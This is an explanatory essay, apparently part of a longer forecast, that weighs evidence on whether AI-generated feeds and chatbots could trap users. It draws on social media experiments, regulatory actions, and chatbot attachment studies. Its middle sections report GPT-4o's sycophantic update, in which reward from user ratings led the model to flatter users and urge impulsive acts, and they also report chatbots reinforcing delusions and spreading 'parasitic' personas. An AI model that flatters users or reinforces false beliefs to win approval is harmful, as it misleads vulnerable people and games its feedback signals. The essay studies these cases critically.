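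Cost was a serious obstacle. At the reported million dollars a day, Sora cost one to two dollars per user per day. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.3 billion, or about 18 cents a day for each person who used its apps. With the same revenue per person, Sora would have covered less than a fifth of its costs. Its in-app purchases totaled about $2.1 million over its lifetime, enough to run it for two days. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentions reports that it cost more than $15 million a day.

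This obstacle may not last. Making a video is expensive, but showing it to another million people costs very little, so a feed's operator could make fewer videos and show the best ones to far more people. Generation may also get cheaper. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI is considering bringing Sora back.

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, the same month Sora launched. Meta says that the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day tripled in the year to the last quarter of 2025. But as Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines AI-Powered System Improvements* points out, many people were probably just trying Vibes when it was new. The figure also covers only people who made something, so it doesn't show how long anyone watched or whether they came back.

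Sora's decline is evidence that generated video is not yet compelling, but it is weaker evidence about what generated video could become. OpenAI said at launch that it was not tuning Sora's feed for time spent, so Sora was not a test of the sort of feed that traps Miro. Sora also had to draw people away from apps where their friends and favourite creators already were. If generated videos do come to hold people, it will more likely happen inside TikTok, YouTube or Instagram, where the feed can show a generated video only when it ranks above the other available videos.

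### Time spent on ordinary feeds

Meta's feeds are getting better at holding attention. In the first quarter of 2026, improved recommendations raised the time people spent on Instagram Reels by 10%. Total video time on Facebook rose by more than 8% worldwide, which Meta described as its largest quarterly gain in four years. In the previous quarter, changes to Threads, Meta's text-based app, raised the time people spent on it by 20%.

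These figures come from a company that chooses which numbers to publish and wants to reassure investors about its spending on AI. They are percentages rather than minutes, so they don't show how much of anyone's day the apps take up. Some of the extra time probably replaced time spent on television or other apps.

Across social media platforms as a whole, however, average time spent peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, to about two hours and 20 minutes a day. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found this by analysing survey answers from about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries, collected by the research company GWI. Time spent fell most among young people, though North America was an exception. Better algorithms therefore don't always increase the time people spend on social media, although people are bad at estimating their own use and the data end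 before Meta's recent gains.

### Do people stay because they like it?

Heavy users may just be enjoying themselves. Ruby Thelot, who teaches design and media theory at New York University, defended this view in an article for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in social media companies. Thelot argues that people use these platforms more than ever and say they are satisfied. On this account, the apps seem worse to those who complain because they have often got older and want different things, and believing that a company has trapped them gives them an excuse not to leave.

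Thelot relies on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, whose 2026 entertainment study surveyed 30,886 customers. It found that satisfaction with social media rose by 1%, to 75 out of 100. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real* replies that the survey asks about qualities such as loading speed, ease of navigation and the freshness of content. Someone could rate an app highly on all of these and still wish they had spent the evening doing something else. A quick, reliable app with endless fresh videos might be harder to put down.

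In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that 404 Media cites, 52% of Americans said they spend too much time on social media and 35% said it stressed them out. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 45% of American teenagers thought they spent too much time on it, up from 36% in 2022. These answers suggest that many people use social media more than they think they should, but they don't show how strongly people want to cut back. People can say they should do something, such as read more novels, without wanting it enough to pay someone to make them do it.

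The word "addiction" may also exaggerate the problem. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that 18% of the Instagram users they surveyed thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Many of those who thought they were addicted may have had a strong habit instead, which is easier to break.

### Paying people to use their phones less

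Experiments show better than polls whether people stay by choice, because participants have to act on what they say. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran the most informative one in 2020, with about 2,000 American Android users. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers. At the start, they spent about two and a half hours a day on these in total.

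Some participants received a feature that let them set daily time limits for each app. Using it was optional, and nobody paid them to do so. Over 12 weeks, this group used the apps for an average of 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16%. This is good evidence of a self-control problem, since people who always did what they wanted would have no reason to limit their future use.

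The researchers offered another randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less one month made people want them less the next, as we would expect if use is habit-forming.

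Allcott and colleagues then built an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps without self-control problems. They attributed 31% of use to these problems, or about 45 minutes a day for the average participant. The number depends on the model's assumptions, but the experiment makes it hard to believe that the true share is zero. The estimate also partly supports Thelot's argument, because it implies that people wanted more than two thirds of their use.

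That 31% is a share of time, not of people, so it could come from most users scrolling a little too long or from a minority scrolling far too long. Only the second case would resemble Miro's condition.

#### Leaving altogether

Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Gentzkow, Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of those who would accept roughly that much or less to deactivate their accounts.

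Quitting Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They became slightly happier, less politically polarised and less well informed about the news. Several weeks after they were free to return, their Facebook use was still more than 20% below the control group's. They also asked for less money to give it up again, so some had probably overestimated how much they would miss it.

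A much larger experiment before the 2020 election included about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. People who stayed off the platform for six weeks reported better moods than people who stayed off for one, but the gains were only 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of emotional wellbeing to about the 52nd.

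These experiments show that most participants could leave for a month when somebody paid them and checked. They may have missed the people who would find it hardest. The 2018 trial's comparison excluded anyone who wanted far more than $100 to leave, and such a high demand could mean either that the person loved Facebook or that they couldn't cope without it. The trials also took place when feeds relied less on short videos from strangers than they do now.

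#### Wishing that everyone would leave

Some people stay on a platform because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money was at stake, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

If other students stayed, the average user wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram, which economists would usually take as evidence that users valued both apps. If the other students would leave too, users were instead willing to pay for that arrangement, by an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

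These students may have had good self-control. Each had sensible reasons to stay while their friends were there, since leaving alone would mean missing jokes and invitations. More willpower or blocking software wouldn't change that. 404 Media makes a similar point about adults who need LinkedIn to find a job or Facebook to follow their child's school.

The results come from students, who may be unusually worried about missing out, and a month away from TikTok is not the same as TikTok shutting down. But the results show why heavy use and a refusal to leave are poor evidence of satisfaction. They also suggest a weakness in feeds made entirely by AI, where users would have no friends to miss. Such a feed would have to rely on its videos or an AI companion to bring people back.

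### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age led to addictive use and contributed to her depression. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous.

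The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The case matters legally because it concerned the apps' design, not what people posted on them. It is limited evidence about the public because the jury had to decide only what had happened to one person.

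Meta then agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the risks. Meta denies the allegations, so the settlement is not a finding that they are true. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the changes it promised for users under 18:

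- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- the option of a feed that no algorithm personalises

The two-hour limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. This condition addresses the risk that users will move to a competitor if only one company restricts its feed.

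Meta had publicly promoted a "Take a Break" feature, but an internal document that emerged at the trial showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. The other 98% may have been content, or they may never have noticed the feature. The adults in the 2020 experiment made good use of their time limits, but they had volunteered for a study of their phone use and the researchers had shown them how the limits worked. The judge must still approve the settlement.

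In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission was concerned that infinite scrolling puts people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and suggested disabling infinite scrolling over time (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*). It also accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it (StartupCafe, *UE*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

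In November the Commission turned to the feed algorithm itself. It complained that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Investigators studied about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

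If that is right, some users are telling TikTok what they want and getting something else. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people explicitly ask for, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. A proposed European law would forbid platforms from relying on engagement signals alone when they recommend content to children. Both changes would weaken the optimisation loop by making it rely less on watch time. They wouldn't help someone who explicitly asks for more of what they later regret watching.

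The November findings are also preliminary, and TikTok can still challenge them. The company may already have better evidence than the investigators do. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, when TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it left about 10% of its users without them as a control group. Comparing those users with everyone else could show how much the changes affected what people watched and whether they made it easier to stop watching.

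## Have some people already crossed the threshold?

A small number of people already seem unable to leave an AI they have become attached to, usually a chatbot rather than a video feed. They are too small a share of the public for society to have crossed the threshold. They still matter to the forecast because they could be the first of many, though they could instead be people whose illness or isolation makes them unusually susceptible.

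### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed its instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

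The flattery came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that reward signals score highly. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and later admitted this was a mistake.

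As in Miro's story, a company adjusted its product towards what users approved of and unintentionally made it worse for them. Unlike NetMe's users, people noticed within days. OpenAI gave no figures on whether anyone used the flattering version for longer or found it harder to stop, so the episode shows that user feedback can produce flattery, but not that flattery keeps people using a product.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

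On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) reports that many people in online communities built around AI personas grieved as if a friend or lover had died. A campaign, which *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* calls the Keep4o movement, got the old model back within days. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* claims that GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, so some users may have been protesting a change that was good for them.

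The protest shows that some people strongly preferred GPT-4o, but not that they wanted to stop using it and couldn't. Some had probably just grown used to its style, and people also complain when shops discontinue ordinary products. But people rarely mourn those products as some users mourned GPT-4o, and a company will find it harder to withdraw a harmful product if the people it harms demand it back.

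### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The table converts its percentages into numbers of users, based on the 500 million weekly users of that spring and the roughly 800 million that Sam Altman claimed in October.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 500 million | People, out of 800 million |
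|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because the same person may appear in more than one. They also cover only one week, so the total over a year would be higher if different people showed signs at different times.

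The largest uncertainty comes from false positives, which can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's software finds both. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others, it will flag about five more people. The total would then match OpenAI's figure of seven in 10,000, but only two of the seven would have shown real signs. The software could also miss people who never write about their symptoms. OpenAI accepts that there are false positives and warns that the estimates may change materially.

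Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and people in distress may turn to ChatGPT because it is available in the middle of the night.

The attachment figure comes closest to the predicted condition. OpenAI looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and found possible signs in about one weekly user in 670. That share would have to grow 67-fold to reach one in ten.

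### Delusions

In a 2025 case report, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but became ill again three months later.

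She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could read what the chatbot wrote, but they couldn't know what would have happened if she had never used it. Any single case has this problem, and more cases don't solve it without a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots.

A chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse. When a person describes messages from the dead, a friend will eventually object or call someone, but a sycophantic chatbot may agree for hours. OpenAI has listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards need strengthening. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* think chatbots are particularly likely to reinforce harmful thoughts in people with a history of mental illness.

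This persuasion differs from the kind in the trials because the person usually already has the idea, or at least wants it to be true, and the chatbot supports it. That can be very dangerous for them, but it is poor evidence that an AI could implant a strange belief in any chosen person.

Much also depends on how a company trains its model. On OpenAI's own automated test of mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so neither number measures how the models behave in ordinary use.

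### "Parasitic AI"

For her report, Lopez read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, looking for people whose chatbots had led them into odd behaviour. In the typical case, someone announces in April 2025 that they have "awakened" their ChatGPT, which now has a name and a personality. By May they are posting its manifestos, often about spirals and consciousness, and have stopped posting about their old interests. By July almost everything they post is AI-written.

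Many of these users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that a user can recreate it later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer ChatGPT model, and they worked about half the time.

She calls the harmful cases parasitic. A parasite doesn't need intentions to spread, and a persona whose messages encourage people to share it will spread further than one whose messages don't. She considers most cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, but she says most don't involve psychosis and suspects that some users benefit.

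This is weak evidence about how often any of it happens. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, and she gives no count of cases or estimate of how many users never had such an experience. Her search could easily find people who post manifestos, but not people who had a mystical conversation with ChatGPT and took it no further. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she didn't compare these users with others. Reddit users who write about their drug use may simply be easier to classify.

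One commenter objected that Lopez had barely asked what the users believed. The commenter argued that if someone sincerely thinks a conscious being is trapped and needs help, posting its messages is misguided charity, and that describing this as an infection is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that good intentions don't rule out parasitism, because an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful too. But she conceded that she had avoided analysing the users' psychology. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post by another writer, notes that the discussion has been fairly descriptive and asks what the parasite theory would predict.

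Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April, which she attributes mainly to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Hackenburg and colleagues separately found that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than an older one. If an update was responsible, one company's routine change caused many people to succumb at about the same time. However, a few seeds going viral on Reddit, or people copying each other's posts, would produce a similar surge.

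Many users also recovered, unlike Miro. Lopez reports that some lost faith when the AI told too blatant a lie, and that the phenomenon declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Trials can separate a chatbot's effects from existing differences between people who seek one out and people who don't. In the largest early trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants received $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

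On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the change of season could explain both changes.

People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of both. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and let participants choose how long to use it. For example, a person whose relationship ended in week two might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

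The chatbot's design affected how long people used it. The group with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, though speaking may just take longer than typing. The voice groups used the chatbot more, but for the same amount of use they were less emotionally dependent than the text group.

Hardly any participants became absorbed in the chatbot. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on a task that required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Most had never used an AI companion before. Participants with earlier experience ended the month more dependent, as did those who trusted the chatbot more, but the researchers treat these patterns as exploratory.

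### Later trials of AI companions

Guingrich and Graziano supplied the missing control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

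When the researchers followed up four weeks later, 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing after the study ended, but only 14 in the Replika group had kept talking to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, says this complicates the idea that they are inherently addictive. The result supports that point, at least for ordinary people whom a researcher has asked to try a companion, but it is weaker evidence about somebody who downloads Replika at a low point in their life.

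In an earlier week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot felt less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. People can get this kind of brief relief without any lasting benefit, and the relief may be what brings them back.

The most relevant trial distinguished liking an AI from wanting it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations at different strengths. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

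At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. But people who talked to warm versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended, and were about six points keener to seek out AI companionship in future. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants' emotional and social health did not measurably improve.

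Wanting something more while liking it less is a pattern from addiction research, and it describes Miro well. Kirk and colleagues found it in 23% of participants, but they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting were each rising or falling, and random drift could put about a quarter of people in each group. Their comparison between warm and cold versions of the AI is more trustworthy. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. When warm models used for emotional conversations were compared with cold models used for political ones, it was one extra person for every 11.

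Moderately warm versions of the model were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the most appealing level of warmth, so companies may not gain much more from warmth alone.

The participants talked to the AI because the study required it, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would use it compulsively. Testing that requires following people who chose a companion themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with people. But about a quarter of those who replied (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether. Almost two thirds of the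 original group never answered the second survey, though, and the most absorbed users may be among them.

### The first of many, or a separate group?

On one reading, everyone has some level of AI appeal they couldn't resist, and today's chatbots have affected only these people because their level is the lowest. As chatbots improve, people with slightly higher levels would be affected too. On the other reading, the cases depend on something most people don't have, such as a tendency to psychosis or a life with almost no human company. Better chatbots might then harm that group more without ever affecting anyone else.

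The case reports mostly suggest that the people affected are a separate, more vulnerable group. The woman who thought she was hearing from her brother had several medical risk factors, and Lopez's list of predictors includes many such factors. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that heavy, dependent use worsens loneliness particularly among people who already lack human support.

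The trials fit an early tail somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues found signs of growing attachment in a sample that resembled the British public, though the effects were small. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users by loneliness, mental health and similar measures, and the 31 more vulnerable ones reported no more effect on their social lives than the other 47. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference.

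The second reading offers limited comfort, because vulnerability can be common or temporary. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely. Most people will at some point lose a partner, move to a city where they know nobody or sleep badly for a week. If a product could hold anyone who encountered it at such a time, the vulnerable group would eventually include most of the population, but it would stay small if the product could hold only people prone to psychosis.

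A randomised trial could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would measure people's loneliness, mental health and social support before they used a chatbot, then randomly give them either the current model or a more engaging one. They would look for people who wanted to cut down and failed, not just heavy users. If the separate-group reading is right, nearly all the extra cases on the more engaging model would be people who were at high risk from the start. If the early-tail reading is right, some would be people who had shown no unusual risk at the start, and their share would rise with each better model.

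Deliberately giving people a chatbot that might trap them would be unethical, but companies already hold some of the data. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, so it could now check whether signs of attachment increased in that group and who showed them. It could also follow the heaviest users of GPT-4o through the days in August 2025 when the model was unavailable, to see how many switched to another chatbot, used ChatGPT less or came straight back. Researchers studying delusions would also need medical records to see whether new cases of psychosis are rising among heavy users with no earlier diagnosis.

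## How could gradual improvement produce a sudden change?

AI could improve at a steady pace and still capture people suddenly. The forecast requires only a jump in effects, in which models or feeds hold or persuade many more people within a short time. This can happen without a jump in capability, in which the models or feeds themselves become much better within a short time.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a jump of this kind in air travel. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster, but this didn't improve the record time across the Atlantic because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. In 1919 one did, crossing about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The record jumped because years of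 improvement in speed affected it all at once, when range passed a fixed requirement.

Generated video could similarly need to earn more than it costs before companies use it widely. OpenAI's Sora app would have covered less than a fifth of its costs even if it had earned as much per user as Meta does. In a hypothetical case where revenue covers a fifth of the cost and the cost halves every year, revenue would cover 40% of the cost after one year, 80% after two and 160% after three. A company would have little reason to fill its feed with generated clips after two years but a strong reason after three, when the clips would also have had three years to improve.

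### One more clip

Small improvements in a feed can also have large effects on how long people stay. Suppose that after each clip a viewer watches another with probability *p*, which stays the same throughout the session. The average number of clips, *N*, is then 1/(1 − *p*). This is because the viewer always watches one clip and then, with probability *p*, watches an average of *N* more, so *N* = 1 + *pN*.

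The table uses invented probabilities and clips of 15 seconds. The last column assumes that something always ends the session after an hour.

| Chance of watching another clip | Average clips | Average session | Sessions longer than 50 minutes | Average session with a one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 5 minutes | about 1 in 30,000 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 25 minutes | 13% | 23 minutes |
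| 99.5% | 200 | 50 minutes | 37% | 35 minutes |

A viewer would barely notice the difference between the first two feeds from one clip to the next. Five clips in a hundred end the session on the first feed, compared with one in a hundred on the second. But sessions on the second feed last five times as long on average, and very long sessions go from very rare to common.

Whether this would look sudden depends on how the feed improves. If the chance of watching another clip rose by one percentage point a year from 95%, the average session would last 5 minutes at first, then about 6, 8, 12 and 25 minutes in successive years, and the year after that nobody would ever stop. This is unlikely, because the company would have to prevent a larger share of the remaining exits to gain each extra point. If it instead prevented a tenth of the remaining exits each year, sessions would lengthen steadily,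 by about 11% a year. If Meta's reported 10% increase in time spent on Reels came entirely from longer sessions, it would require about 9% fewer exits per clip.

The weakest assumption is that *p*, the chance of continuing, stays constant. It falls when people get tired, their bus arrives, or their battery runs out. If a session can't last more than an hour, a feed that already holds people that long can add viewing time only by getting them to open the app more often. The chance of continuing could also rise during a session if people stop paying attention to whether they want to go on. The formula covers only engagement, not what the viewer believes afterwards.

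### People with different limits

Gradual improvement could also produce a sudden change because people differ in how strong a pull they can resist. Suppose each person has a limit beyond which they can no longer reliably leave a product, and these limits follow a bell curve. If a product's pull is two standard deviations below the average limit, about 2% of people are unable to reliably leave. Raising the pull by one standard deviation increases that share to 16%, and raising it by the same amount again increases it to 50%. The second increase adds 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for the first.

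If pull rose by half a standard deviation a year, the share of people captured would rise from 2% to 7%, 16%, 31% and then 50% over four years. After the first year, someone could reasonably say that 93% of people were fine and that the problem affected a small minority.

Gradual improvement would be enough to make many people succumb at about the same time, as predicted in Miro's story, without anyone inventing a much better feed. Most people's ability to resist lies near the middle of a bell curve, so a feed whose pull gradually increases overcomes many of them within a short period.

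The early growth would be small in absolute terms but fast in proportion. If the pull rose from four standard deviations below the average limit to three below, the captured share would grow about fortyfold, from roughly 0.003% to 0.13%. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. If that figure measured capture, which it doesn't, ChatGPT's pull would be about three standard deviations below the average limit and would have to rise by about 1.7 standard deviations to capture one person in ten. Nobody has measured pull on such a scale, so this example can't be used to predict when that would happen.

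The bell curve is also an assumption. If today's cases come from a separate group of vulnerable people, a graph of people's limits would have a small hump for them and a much larger one, at higher limits, for everybody else. The share of people captured would rise to perhaps 2% and then stay there while products went on improving. Forecasts that extended the early growth would be much too high, but the plateau would not prove that better products could never capture the larger group.

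### When people follow each other

So far each person has acted alone. In reality, people join platforms partly because their friends are there, which can turn a small change into a very large one. Mark Granovetter, a sociologist, described the clearest model of this. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a personal threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. (This threshold belongs to one person, unlike the threshold for a whole population in the forecast about AI.)

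In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, and the riot would end there.

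Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds were almost identical. For the same reason, two countries with very similar people could end up with very different levels of social media use.

Granovetter also found a jump when thresholds followed a bell curve instead of being evenly spaced. When the average threshold is 25 and people's thresholds are fairly similar, only a few people riot. Increasing the spread gradually raises the number to about six. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is still 25, but enough people now have low thresholds to set off the rest.

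A steadily improving product could cause a similar jump. Suppose people join an AI-driven platform once enough others use it, and that thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each year the product gets slightly better, so the average person needs one percentage point fewer people to be there before joining:

| Average threshold | Share of people who end up joining |
|---|---|
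| 25% | 0.8% |
| 24% | 1.1% |
| 23% | 1.6% |
| 22% | 2.7% |
| 21% | practically everyone |

These numbers are invented, but the result follows from Granovetter's model. In the last year, if everyone checks once a week how many others have joined, the share who have joined is only 7% after ten weeks. It reaches 15% after thirteen weeks, 71% after fifteen and nearly 100% after sixteen. A regulator with quarterly figures would see the product go from niche to universal between two consecutive reports.

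#### How far real groups behave like this

Real people don't follow exact rules. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) tested what happens when people sometimes act at random. Each simulated person usually obeyed their threshold but sometimes joined too early, held back or dropped out. These errors happened about 3% of the time overall.

One simulation drew groups of 100 from a population at Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because somebody always happened to fill the gap that would have stopped the cascade. Some cascades even began in groups that had too few natural instigators. Randomness therefore made the outcome less sensitive to any one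 person without preventing sudden change.

Macy and Evtushenko also note that Granovetter's original paper contained no empirical test. Later experiments provide some evidence. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes groups in which a committed minority tried to change the group's convention. The tipping point was around a quarter of the group. A minority of 22% or 23% would appear to fail, with about as little effect as one of 10%. In one case, adding a single person turned a minority with no converts into a successful one.

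However, according to a critique of *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, participants met only in pairs and earned ten cents each time they coordinated with a partner, so they may have switched for the money without changing their minds. This weakens the comparison with beliefs more than the comparison with platforms, because someone who joins an app to be with friends is also trying to coordinate and doesn't have to be convinced of anything.

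People mostly notice their own friends, whereas Granovetter's simple model assumes that everyone sees everyone else. This is a more serious problem for predictions about a whole country. If each school or workplace changed abruptly but at a different time, the national total could still rise smoothly. Granovetter cites research finding that the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents, although they all happened within five days.

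Cascades can also run in reverse. One of Granovetter's examples is a boring lecture that nobody leaves because too few others have left. The college students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok together were in a similar position. A platform that people use because their friends do could therefore lose its users abruptly once enough of them left. People don't need their friends to use an AI companion for it to be useful to them, so a cascade is less likely in either direction.

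### Ability that nobody has used yet

Companies could also cause a sudden change by starting to use abilities their models already have. In 2026 a political blogger asked readers to tell his writing from AI imitations, and most could not. One online commenter found the imitations obvious, because they were slick and clever while the blogger writes plainly, but thought current models could already do much better.

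The argument is that a model has to learn how to write like many different people during its initial training, and post-training then gives it one recognisable voice. If the company developing it cares mainly about programming, it has little reason to make the model write well or to preserve its ability to imitate others. The familiar signs of AI writing would then reflect the company's priorities and be weak evidence of what the model could do.

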